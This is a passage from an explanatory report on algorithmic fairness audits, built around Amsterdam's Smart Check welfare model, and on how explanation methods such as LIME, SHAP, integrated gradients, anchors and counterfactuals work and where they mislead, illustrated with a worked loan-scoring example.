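| Wrongly flagged, among those who did not need investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants in the group | 17.7% | 13.7% |

As with COMPAS, which group the model appears to treat worse depends on the measure. A non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate was much more likely to be flagged, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose the measure in the last row to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then retrained the model, weighting past cases by the applicant's nationality and whether the application had needed investigation. On the earlier applications, this removed most of the gap between people with Western and non-Western nationalities.

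The gap reappeared in the opposite direction when the city tried the new version on live applications in 2023. Smart Check now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Lighthouse Reports partly attributed the excess flags to the training data, in which more than half of the cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. It found the reversed bias harder to explain, even though anyone with the code could read the model. A gap in outcomes depends on who applies and how investigators judge them, as well as on the formula. Some of this gap may also have been due to chance, because the pilot covered only about 1,600 applications.

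The city gives a more favourable account. The Algorithm Register's entry *Researchworthiness* says that before the pilot the model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost every sensitive characteristic. A project summary on openresearch.amsterdam says that in the pilot the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. But Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased and that the model was hardly better at finding the right cases. Its figures are less reliable because they came from the city, which could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. Both accounts agree that the city could not rule out discrimination, which is why the project ended in November 2023.

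Smart Check is only one project, but it shows that being able to read a model is not enough to establish that its results are fair. The city found the bias by counting mistakes in each group. Openness still helped, because a council of benefit recipients and their representatives saw the list of variables and objected to year of birth. The city removed potentially discriminatory variables before the pilot. Checking the list for questionable variables is useful and doesn't require an explanation of any particular score.

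The same outcome tests also showed that the caseworkers were biased, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. The city went back to relying on the caseworkers when it dropped the model.

### Who escapes an audit

An audit can only compare groups that are recorded in the data and that the auditors think to compare. Lighthouse Reports found that Smart Check was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, and that the retraining had widened this gap. The city had missed it because its bias analysis did not consider whether applicants had children. Other authorities have checked even less. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and the French social security agency CNAF confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

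An explanation has an advantage when the data needed to compare groups doesn't exist. If Anna's lender has no record of ethnicity, it can't compare approval rates by ethnicity, but someone who learned about the postcode bonus could still look up who lives in the favoured postcode and start asking questions.

Bias is also harder to detect in small groups. The lender's gap of 25 points was obvious with 100 applicants from each area, but with 20 from each, the standard error would be about 13 points and the gap could well be due to chance. Auditors soon face this problem when they combine traits, for example by looking at older women from one ethnic minority. Ferrara shows that the usual fixed thresholds raise false alarms in small groups and miss real gaps in large ones. The thesis proposes calculating the smallest gap an audit could detect in a group of a given size, so that auditors know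 when they have too little data to draw a conclusion. This is more honest than using a fixed threshold, but it leaves the smallest groups unprotected. According to the Pulitzer Center, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, warned the city that a model might look fair to migrants overall but still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes.

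Equal approval rates can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose the lender whose groups live in different places adds a second bonus of 20 points for people with a steady income who use a certain bank. If 80% of group B and 20% of group A use that bank, the two bonuses balance and the lender approves the same share of each group. An audit by ethnic group would show nothing wrong, but an applicant like Anna, with neither the postcode nor the bank, would still be refused while someone whose finances are no better is approved. Popoola and Sheppard call it procedural bias when a model's decision process differs between people because of their protected traits, and they stress that such a model can pass every standard test of its outcomes.

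### What feature attributions can add

If outcomes can hide this kind of bias, an auditor might look at the reasons behind them. The most common tools for this produce feature attributions, which are numbers meant to measure how much each feature contributed to an output. The auditor might hope to see a large number for ethnicity if the system is biased and zero if it isn't.

The numbers don't work that way when features are correlated. Popoola and Sheppard describe a version of the popular method SHAP that compares the expected output with and without knowing a given feature. Suppose an auditor adds ethnicity to the list of features for the lender with the postcode bonus. The lender approves 25% of all applicants but 32.5% of group A, so learning that someone belongs to group A raises the expected approval rate by 7.5 percentage points, even though the formula ignores ethnicity. Ethnicity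 adds nothing once the auditor also knows the postcode, but SHAP averages the comparisons made with and without the postcode, so ethnicity keeps some of the credit. In the same way, if a lender did use ethnicity directly, part of the credit would go to the postcode, and the discrimination would look milder than it was.

In the extreme case, everyone in group A lives in the favoured postcode and nobody else does. A lender that rewards the postcode and a lender that rewards membership of group A would then make identical decisions about every real applicant, so nobody could tell from those decisions which lender was discriminating directly. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that post-hoc explanations based only on a model's inputs and outputs cannot be used to certify that the model's reasoning is fair. They argue that certification would require assumptions about cause and effect that the data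 alone cannot provide.

An auditor who can run the system on invented applicants can learn more, because she can change an applicant's ethnicity and keep the postcode the same. If the decision changes, the system is using ethnicity directly. This test doesn't show whether the system's use of postcode is biased, because an applicant from another ethnic group might also have lived somewhere else. To decide whether to change the postcode along with the ethnicity, the auditor needs a view about why people live where they do.

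Attributions may still help flag possible bias. Ferrara proposes training a second model to predict each person's protected trait from the attributions alone. If it does better than chance, the system's reasons differ between the groups, even if approval rates are equal. This test might well have flagged the lender with the two balancing bonuses. But it would also flag a lender whose groups differ only in how many people have a steady income, and somebody would have to judge whether that difference is a fair reason to refuse more of one group.

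## How the main explanation methods work

There are several ways to calculate feature attributions, and they can give different numbers for the same decision. Other post-hoc explanations use rules or examples instead of numbers. Anna's refusal can serve as a test for all of them. If each feature counts as 1 when it is true of an applicant and 0 when it is not, the lender's formula is:

score = 30 × income + 20 × low debt + 10 × job + 20 × income × postcode

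Anna scores 50, and the average over all sixteen kinds of applicant is 35.

The simplest method is to change one feature at a time and run the model again. Anna would lose 30 points without her steady income and 20 without her low debt. Two years in the job would add 10 points, and a favoured postcode would add 20. The method only requires the ability to submit invented applications, but it can miss the combined effect of features that work together. For an applicant with none of the four features, a favoured postcode alone adds nothing and a steady income alone adds 30 points, but together they add 50. The more complex methods differ mostly in how they handle such combinations and in which other inputs they compare the case with.

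### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a simple formula that imitates the opaque model only for inputs close to one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

1. Create many altered versions of the input, for example by deleting random words from a text or greying out patches of an image.
2. Run the opaque model on each version and record the output.
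3. Give each version a weight, which is larger the closer it is to the original.
4. Fit a linear formula with a small number of features to the weighted results, and report its coefficients.

An altered version at distance D from the original has weight exp(−D²/σ²), where σ controls how quickly the weights fall as D increases. The software chooses the simple formula g that minimises the sum of weight × (f(z) − g(z))² over all altered versions z, where f is the opaque model.

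Anna's lender can use all sixteen kinds of applicant instead of a random sample. Suppose it sets σ so that each difference from Anna divides an applicant's weight by four. The fitted formula then has coefficients of 34 for income, 20 for low debt, 10 for time in the job and 16 for postcode. Only people with a steady income can get the 20-point postcode bonus, and they make up 80% of the weighted group, so a favoured postcode is worth 16 points on average.

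These numbers depend on σ. If all sixteen kinds count equally, the postcode coefficient falls to 10, the same as the coefficient for time in the job, and the income coefficient rises to 40. If the weights fall very steeply, the postcode coefficient approaches 20 and the income coefficient approaches 30, matching the one-at-a-time changes. None of these settings is the correct one, and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes LIME's usual choices as heuristic. With most real models the altered versions are a random sample, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a further source of uncertainty.

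LIME can still expose crude mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on a classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism and labeled 94% of test posts correctly. In LIME's explanation for one post, the most important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism category. Someone who saw these words would know not to trust the 94% accuracy figure.

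The coefficients describe the model's behaviour for one applicant, though readers may mistake them for its general policy. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) points out that one refused applicant's coefficients would differ from another's, because a straight line can touch a curve at one point without following it everywhere. If Anna had no steady income, the same procedure would give a postcode coefficient of 4 instead of 16.

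### SHAP

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a joint cost or gain. Babic and colleagues illustrate the rule with two friends who share a $20 taxi ride. If Alice books first, her ride costs $10, and adding Bob costs another $10. If Bob books first, his ride costs $15, and adding Alice costs another $5. Each person's share, called a Shapley value, is the average of what that person adds to the cost in the two orders, which is $7.50 for Alice and $12.50 for Bob.

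Lundberg and Lee apply the same idea to a model's features. Imagine someone who learns the facts about Anna one at a time and updates the score they expect her to have. A feature's SHAP value is the average change in the expected score when they learn that feature, taken over every possible order. As a formula, the value for feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

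Here M is the number of features, S is a set of features that does not include i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the expected output given only the features in S. The sum runs over every such set. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

For Anna's postcode, only the bonus matters, because the other points do not depend on where she lives. In half of the 24 possible orders, her income comes before her postcode. Someone who knows that she has a steady income but doesn't know her postcode expects a bonus of 10 points, since half of applicants live in the favoured postcode. Learning that she does not live there reduces the expected bonus by 10. In the other half of the orders, the postcode comes first. The expected bonus is then only 5, because a quarter of applicants have both features, and learning the postcode reduces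 it by 5. The average is:

½ × (−10) + ½ × (−5) = −7.5

The other values are +17.5 for income, +10 for low debt and −5 for time in the job. The four values and the average score of 35 add up to Anna's score of 50. The postcode therefore ranks below debt, although changing either feature alone would move her score by 20 points. Income gets 2.5 of its 17.5 points from a bonus that Anna did not receive. This happens because the bonus seems more likely when her income is considered first.

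Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind with three properties:

- the attributions add up to the model's output;
- a missing feature has an attribution of zero;
- if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution does not fall.

But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the result is unique only once someone has decided how to calculate v(S), that is, how to handle the features that are not yet known. Lundberg and Lee's definition averages over people who share the known features. This version gives ethnicity some of the credit for a postcode rule. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, describe another widely used version, which fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones. A feature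 that the model ignores then always gets zero credit, but the software may have to run the model on combinations of features that no real person has. The two versions agree for Anna's lender because its features are independent.

The starting point matters too. According to *The Explanation Game* (2019), it is typically either the average output or the output for a chosen baseline input. Three reasonable choices give very different accounts of Anna's score:

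| Starting point | Income | Low debt | Job | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (35 points) | +17.5 | +10 | −5 | −7.5 |
| Applicant with none of the four features (0 points) | +30 | +20 | 0 | 0 |
| Applicant with all four features (80 points) | 0 | 0 | −10 | −20 |

Every row adds up to 50 and follows the formula. The last row is probably the closest to what Anna wants to know, since it compares her with someone who got the loan. But if the lender sent her the middle row, she might conclude that her postcode made no difference, when a favoured postcode would have got her the loan. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, warn against this reading and against assuming that a positive attribution means increasing the feature would increase the output. The size can mislead too, since the postcode's −7.5 does not mean that moving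 would add 7.5 points.

The lender also has to choose whether to explain the score or the decision. If it applied SHAP to the decision, the starting point would be the 25% of applicants it approves. Income would then add about 16 percentage points to Anna's chance of approval and low debt about 11, while time in the job and postcode would each subtract 26. Time in the job has the smallest effect on her score, but it would tie with postcode for the largest effect on the decision, because changing either one would get her the loan.

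Exact SHAP values take a lot of computing. Four features form 16 sets, but 46 features, the number in the later pneumonia dataset, form about 70 trillion. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes two practical versions. Kernel SHAP estimates the values by fitting a line as LIME does, but with weights chosen to produce Shapley values. It works with any model whose outputs the user can obtain. Tree SHAP works only with models made of decision trees.

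### Gradients and heat maps

An X-ray can have hundreds of thousands of pixels, so running a network again for every pixel would be slow. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses gradients instead. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay the same. The calculation that developers use to train a network can also find the gradient for every pixel in a single pass. Software then makes a heat map by shading each pixel according to the size of its gradient, ignoring its sign. The method requires access to the network's internals, so people who can only submit images cannot use it.

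If Anna's features could take any value between 0 and 1, the gradients of her score would be 30, 20, 10 and 20, the same as the one-at-a-time changes. But the gradients of the decision would all be zero, because no tiny change would take her from 50 points to 60. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider this a basic fault of gradients. In their example, an output rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. When the input is 2, the gradient is zero, although that input is the only reason the output is not 0.

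They propose integrated gradients, which add up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the model's output, and α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Software approximates the integral by calculating gradients at points along the path, typically 20 to 300 of them.

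For Anna, one possible baseline is an imaginary applicant with a value of 0.5 for every feature, who scores 35. On the way from this applicant to Anna, income rises from 0.5 to 1 and postcode falls from 0.5 to 0. The gradient for postcode is 20 × income, so it rises from 10 to 20 and averages 15. Multiplying 15 by the change in postcode, −0.5, gives an attribution of −7.5, which is also postcode's SHAP value. The other three attributions also match their SHAP values.

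Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give different results, however. Sundararajan and colleagues consider an output equal to the smaller of two inputs, where one input rises from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients assign all the credit to the input that rises to 1, while Shapley values split it equally. The researchers call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

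For images, the baseline is usually an all-black image. A pixel that is black in the actual image then always gets an attribution of zero, even if the network relies on that pixel being black.

Sundararajan and colleagues made a heat map this way for a network that grades diabetic eye disease. The attributions fell mainly on a few spots that appeared to be lesions. They were positive around the edges of the spots and negative inside, which suggested that the network was relying on the lesions' boundaries. Specialists might use such maps to help decide borderline cases.

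Heat maps made from raw gradients tend to be noisy. Grad-CAM produces a smoother picture by using feature maps, which are coarse grids inside an image network that record where learned patterns appear. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains the steps. The software calculates the gradient of the output with respect to each feature map and averages it into a single weight for that map. It then adds the weighted maps, keeps only the positive values and stretches the result over the original image.

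A bright patch on a heat map shows where the network's output is sensitive, but not what the network detected there. The network could be responding to a chest tube, and a doctor who sees the bright patch over a lung may assume that it marks diseased tissue. DeGrave and colleagues became suspicious of their COVID-19 networks when the heat maps highlighted left-right markers, because a metal token can't be a symptom, but a shortcut inside the lungs would be much harder to notice.

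### Anchors

An anchor is a rule about some of an input's features that almost always determines the model's output, whatever the other features are. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) measure a rule by its precision and coverage. Precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that produce the same output as the case being explained, which must reach a chosen threshold, such as 95%. Coverage is the share of all inputs to which the rule applies. Among rules that meet the precision threshold, they prefer the one with the highest coverage.

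The software builds the rule one condition at a time. With no conditions, 75% of applicants get the same result as Anna, a refusal. The share rises to 87.5% among people with less than two years in the job, and also among people outside the favoured postcode. Adding Anna's steady income or low debt would lower the share, because people with either are refused less often than average. Combining the job and postcode conditions brings the share, known as the rule's precision, to 100%. Anna's anchor is therefore that the lender refuses anyone who has less than two years in the job and lives outside the favoured postcode, whatever their income or debt. It covers a quarter of applicants.

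The anchor leaves out steady income, the feature with the largest SHAP value, because income does not change the decision for an applicant who meets both conditions. The anchor also depends on the threshold. At 85%, either condition alone would be enough, and the lender could give Anna her job as the reason without mentioning her postcode.

Ribeiro and colleagues found an anchor for a model that predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested. The rule predicted rearrest for unmarried Black men with one to five prior offences whose crime was not against property. They concluded that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) used an earlier version of the method, keeping some patches of a zebra photograph and replacing the rest with parts of random images. The network still labelled the image "zebra" about 95%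 of the time, even without a head or four legs in the picture.

Like LIME, the method needs only the model's outputs and a way of generating altered inputs. The Alan Turing Institute lists some drawbacks: the software has to divide numbers such as income into ranges, it needs many samples, and it may find no rule that is precise enough.

People may also assume that the decision would change if the rule no longer applied. Suppose Ben is like Anna except that he has no steady income. Anna's anchor also applies to him, but moving to the favoured postcode would get only Anna a loan.

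### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, illustrate counterfactual explanations with someone who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have got it with £45,000. To find such a change, they look for a new input x′ that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

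Here x is the original input, y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance between the two inputs. The software gradually increases λ, which increases the penalty for missing y′, until it finds an input whose output is close enough to y′.

Anna would be approved with either one of two changes, two years in the job (60 points) or a favoured postcode (70 points). If distance means the number of changed features, the two changes are equally close. But if the lender sets the desired output to exactly 60, the job change scores better under the formula, because the postcode change overshoots by 10 points. The lender could also choose a distance that reflects how difficult each change is, but it would then have to decide whether staying in a job is easier than moving house.

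Wachter and colleagues show how much the choice of distance matters with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, the search gave one student a grade average of 8.4 instead of 2.7, because grades vary over a smaller range than exam scores, so even a large change in them added little to the distance. The search also produced fractions and negative numbers for race, which the data recorded only as 0 or 1, until they restricted race to those values.

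They then divided each change by how much that feature typically varies in the data, and added up the absolute changes instead of their squares. This favours explanations that alter only a few features. The suggestions became much more sensible. For example, one for a student with an above-average prediction was an exam score of 34 instead of 39. For Black students, the suggestions included being white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race.

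The suggestions for white students came from the same network but did not mention race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a feature's absence from a counterfactual does not show that it was irrelevant. If the lender told Anna only that two years in the job would have got her the loan, that would be true, but she could easily conclude that her postcode didn't matter. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several different counterfactuals, which would help here.

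A counterfactual search can work from a model's outputs alone, though access to a network's gradients makes it faster. Günther and colleagues note that the software often uses rough search methods that are not guaranteed to find the nearest change. With images, changes that people can barely see may alter a network's answer, so a counterfactual for an X-ray may be correct but tell a doctor nothing useful.

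### Which methods organisations use

Some of the best figures come from a survey of 118 UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, reported in the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Among firms using AI, 81% used an explanation method. Feature importance, which ranks features across a whole model, was the most common at 72%, followed by SHAP at 64%. More than half of the firms used at least three methods. Gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees, accounted for 32% of all AI uses, so the availability of Tree SHAP may be one reason for SHAP's popularity. The figures for explanation methods are percentages of firms, so they don't show how often a customer like Anna receives an explanation. The authorities planned another survey for 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services*.

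More recent work suggests the same methods remain standard. Babic and colleagues call LIME and SHAP leading methods. Günther and colleagues, writing in November 2026, describe post-hoc explanations of individual outputs as the most prominent way to get an explanation. They also count gradients, anchors and counterfactuals among the popular methods, but popularity in research does not show how many firms or hospitals use them.

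Bilodeau and colleagues list uses of SHAP and integrated gradients in clinical trials, intensive-care alerts, and cancer diagnosis and prognosis. In the clinical trial example, researchers wanted to know which entry requirements they could drop without changing the measured effect on survival. They took a SHAP value near zero to mean that a requirement had no effect, the inference Bilodeau and colleagues warn against.

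## How far the explanations can be trusted

A correctly calculated explanation can still leave people with a false belief about the model. Suppose Ben, the applicant without a steady income, applies again after two years in his job. He still has low debt and still lives outside the favoured postcode, and he scores 30. SHAP divides the gap between his score and the average of 35 among the four features, giving −17.5 for income, +10 for low debt, +5 for time in the job and −2.5 for postcode. Ben might conclude that his postcode is lowering his score slightly. But only people with a steady income get the postcode bonus, so moving would leave his score at 30.

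The −2.5 is the average of −5 and 0. In half of the orders that SHAP considers, Ben's postcode comes before his income, and learning it lowers the expected bonus from the average of 5 points to 0. In the other half, his income has already ruled out the bonus, so learning his postcode changes nothing.

Other lenders could send Ben the same explanation. The three lenders in this table all give 20 points for low debt and 10 for two years in the job, but they treat income and postcode differently.

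| Lender | Steady income | Favoured postcode | Ben's score now | Ben's score if he moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's lender | 30 | 20 with a steady income, otherwise 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Lender B | 35 | 5 for everyone | 30 | 35 |
| Lender C | 25 | 35 with a steady income, otherwise −5 | 30 | 25 |

The average score is 35 at all three lenders, and SHAP produces the same four numbers for Ben at each of them. Moving would leave his score unchanged at Anna's lender, raise it at lender B and lower it at lender C. Ben can't tell from the numbers which effect moving would have at his lender.

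### A proof about SHAP and integrated gradients

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the same thing can happen with any sufficiently flexible type of model. Their theorem covers every attribution method that has two properties, and both SHAP and integrated gradients have them:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the model's output for the case minus its average output over the baseline, meaning the case or cases used for comparison.
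- Linearity: if a model simply adds up a separate contribution from each feature, a feature's attribution is what it would be if the software explained that contribution alone.

They treat reading an explanation as a hypothesis test. Suppose someone sees an attribution for income and has to decide whether the model's output rises or falls when income goes up a little. Sensitivity is the chance that they recognise a rising model, taking the rising model for which that chance is lowest. Specificity is the chance that they recognise a falling model, again in the least favourable case. The theorem is that, whatever rule the person uses to read the attribution:

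specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin already reaches this limit, since it identifies rising and falling models correctly half the time each. A rule that recognises every rising model at least 90% of the time will get some falling models wrong at least 90% of the time.

The reason is easiest to see with a single feature. Completeness makes its attribution equal to the output for the case minus the average output over the baseline. If a model's output rises near the case, changing its outputs only for people far from the case preserves that rise but shifts the average, so the attribution can be given any value. The same is true of a model whose output falls near the case. A rising model and a falling model can therefore have the same attribution, so the attribution can't be used to tell them apart. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

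The proof needs two assumptions. One is that the feature can vary continuously around the case, and that the baseline includes values outside the range the person is asking about. The other is that the type of model is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the case with different behaviour further away. Neural networks of a reasonable size can do this. Linear formulas can't, and most attribution methods describe linear formulas correctly. (The lender's yes-or-no features fall outside the theorem too, although Ben's three lenders show the same problem on a small scale.)

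Plain gradients avoid this problem for very small changes, because they depend only on the model's behavior at the case being explained. But they can mislead about larger changes, which are usually the ones an applicant cares about.

Anyone who can run the model can simply change a feature and look at the result. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a simple version of this for a feature that ought to be irrelevant, such as a watermark on an X-ray. The software runs the model on n random values near the case and reports an effect if the output moves by more than ε in any run. This never raises a false alarm. If the output can change by at most L per unit of input, and the values cover a distance δ, the chance of catching a real effect is, in the worst case:

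1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a distance of 5% and an effect of 1%, five runs detect the effect 92% of the time for one feature. For ten features together, the same reliability requires roughly 20,000 runs, and this number grows exponentially with the number of features.

The lender needs to run the model only once to answer Ben. It changes his postcode, sees that the score is still 30, and can truthfully tell him that moving wouldn't help. So the theorem doesn't rule out accurate answers to precise questions about a decision. But Ben can't run the model himself, so he depends on the lender to ask the right question.

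### What an explanation rules out

The theorem doesn't cover anchors or counterfactuals. In the November 2026 revision of their paper, Günther and colleagues apply a weaker test to both, and to gradients and SHAP. They ask whether an explanation narrows down the predictions the model could make in other cases.

The person who receives an explanation already knows the result for her own case and perhaps the general type of model, such as a decision tree, but many different models fit that knowledge. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if, for a random sample of other cases, it has some chance of ruling out a pattern of predictions that was possible before. An explanation that only repeats the result ("you scored 50 because your score was 50") is perfectly faithful but does not rule out any such pattern.

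Whether a method passes depends on how complex the model is allowed to be.

| Method | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Smooth functions in general, and polynomials of any degree | Smooth functions whose gradients are limited in size and can't change too fast |
| SHAP, in a widely used version | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |
| Anchors with less than 100% precision | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |
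| Counterfactuals that may not be the nearest | Decision trees of any depth, and continuous functions | Decision trees of limited depth |

Two kinds of explanation remain informative for trees of any depth. An anchor with 100% precision, like Anna's, guarantees the result for everyone it covers. The nearest counterfactual guarantees that no smaller change would have altered the decision, though search software may not find it.

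The failures in the table all occur because a complex model can match an explanation in a tiny region and behave in any way elsewhere. If the model is a straight line, its gradient and a single output determine the whole line. But if the line can also have wiggles too small to notice, the gradient at one point can take any value while the predictions stay almost the same. Deep decision trees are similarly flexible. The SHAP values for a case depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for cases that share at least one feature value with it. A deep enough tree can fit any finite set of other cases in branches so narrow that they exclude every case with a shared value.

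Limiting a model's complexity takes this freedom away. A decision tree that reaches each prediction through at most three yes-or-no questions has at most eight possible outputs, so it can't match an explanation and also produce arbitrary predictions for a large number of other people. Collecting more explanations doesn't have the same effect. Günther and colleagues prove that for the complex types of model, any finite number of explanations is still uninformative (for anchors, they show this when the rules don't overlap). The recipient also has to know about the limit, so customers are no better informed if their bank uses a shallow tree without telling them.

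Being informative is a low standard. Ben's SHAP values meet it because they rule out many scoring formulas, but they don't settle whether he should move. The standard is strict in another way, because an explanation has to rule out some possibilities with certainty. An explanation that made one kind of model much more likely without ruling out the others would still count as uninformative. Günther and colleagues leave evidence of that kind to future research.

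Real models are also finite, so in practice it matters how complex is too complex, and the theorems give no threshold. Many UK financial firms use gradient-boosted models, which are sums of small trees, but a sum of several hundred small trees can behave like one very deep tree.

### Worst cases and ordinary models

Bilodeau and colleagues give some evidence against assuming that a lender's model will avoid these failures because it was trained on real data and is tamer than the strange models in the proofs. They first took a family of simple curves, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution. For a range of baselines, the attribution at x = 1 had the wrong sign for more than a quarter of the curves, meaning it was positive where the curve was falling or negative where it was rising.

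They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. Five of the datasets were tables, including one on credit approval, and three were image collections. They tested whether the attributions could predict which way the output would move when a feature changed, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method did much better than chance on images.

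The image results seem less worrying for practice, because the tests treated single pixels as features and people usually read a heat map by region. The results for tabular data are harder to dismiss, but they also give the lender's reply some support, since methods that use only the model's behavior near the case sometimes worked well on ordinary networks. However, Bilodeau and colleagues stress that nobody can tell in advance whether a method will work without knowing a lot about the data and the model.

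### Heat maps that survived random weights

An explanation can look convincing and have little to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests for heat maps. One test replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. If the heat map stays the same throughout, it can't be showing what the network learned.

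In its other test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing useful about the images and does no better than guessing on new ones. Its heat maps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM combines it with Grad-CAM. The maps from both failed methods hardly changed when the weights became random. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which is software that traces the outlines in a picture without using the network.

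The signs of integrated gradients' attributions stopped matching the originals almost as soon as the network's top layers were randomized, but people could still make out the shape of a bird in the heat map. The method multiplies gradients by the difference between the image and the baseline, so the image itself shows through. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst who judged the maps by eye could mistake one from a network trained on random labels for a legitimate explanation.

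Later work reported more favorable results for some saliency methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods it tested that leave the gradients unmodified responded to random weights. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) altered a method whose maps still showed a handwritten 3 after the model was trained on random labels, and the 3 disappeared. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the tests to networks that locate objects, and researchers still apply the tests to new designs.

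For one of those designs, in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), the heat maps from before and after randomisation were more alike by one measure of correlation than by another, so whether a method passes the test can depend on the measure. Passing also shows only that a heat map depends on the network, not that a doctor will draw the right conclusion from it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from Rudin in which software gave almost identical explanations for why a photograph of a dog might show a husky and why it might show a flute.

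### Methods that disagree

If people doubt one explanation, they can try another method and compare. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 22 said they almost always do this. But 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen two explanations for the same loan, one treating a past bankruptcy as a reason to refuse it and the other as a reason to grant it.

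The interviewees expected the methods to pick out the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs, though they didn't expect the numbers to match. Krishna and colleagues turned these expectations into measures, such as the share of the top few features that two explanations have in common. They compared six methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed, across different types of model.

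In a separate online study, 24 data scientists saw pairs of conflicting explanations and were asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. Both groups were small, so the percentages are rough, but they are unlikely to be wrong by enough to make the practice look sound.

Some disagreement between explanation methods is harmless. In the calculations for Anna, LIME gave her postcode +16 and SHAP gave it −7.5. The signs differ because LIME's number measures the value of having a favoured postcode, while SHAP's measures the effect of her not having one. Both numbers describe the same formula correctly, but they can mislead someone who doesn't know what each one measures.

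Agreement between methods doesn't prove an explanation right either. Integrated gradients that start from an imaginary average applicant also give Ben's postcode −2.5, so two respected methods agree on a number that would mislead him. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods agree about them more often. That would spare people some confusion, but it wouldn't show that the explanations are right.

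A single method can also rank features differently when developers retrain a model on the same data. If two features carry nearly the same information, as income and debt-to-income ratio may, a newly trained model might rely mostly on either one, depending on chance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that with such features, no importance ranking can simultaneously reflect each model faithfully, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. Rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. Averaging results from at least 25 retrained models brought reversals below 1%, but it leaves some features tied.

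This matters more for a lender that tells a regulator which features generally drive its decisions than it does for Anna. Her refusal came from one trained model, and SHAP can describe that model correctly even if the next one would be different.

### Explanations as hints for developers

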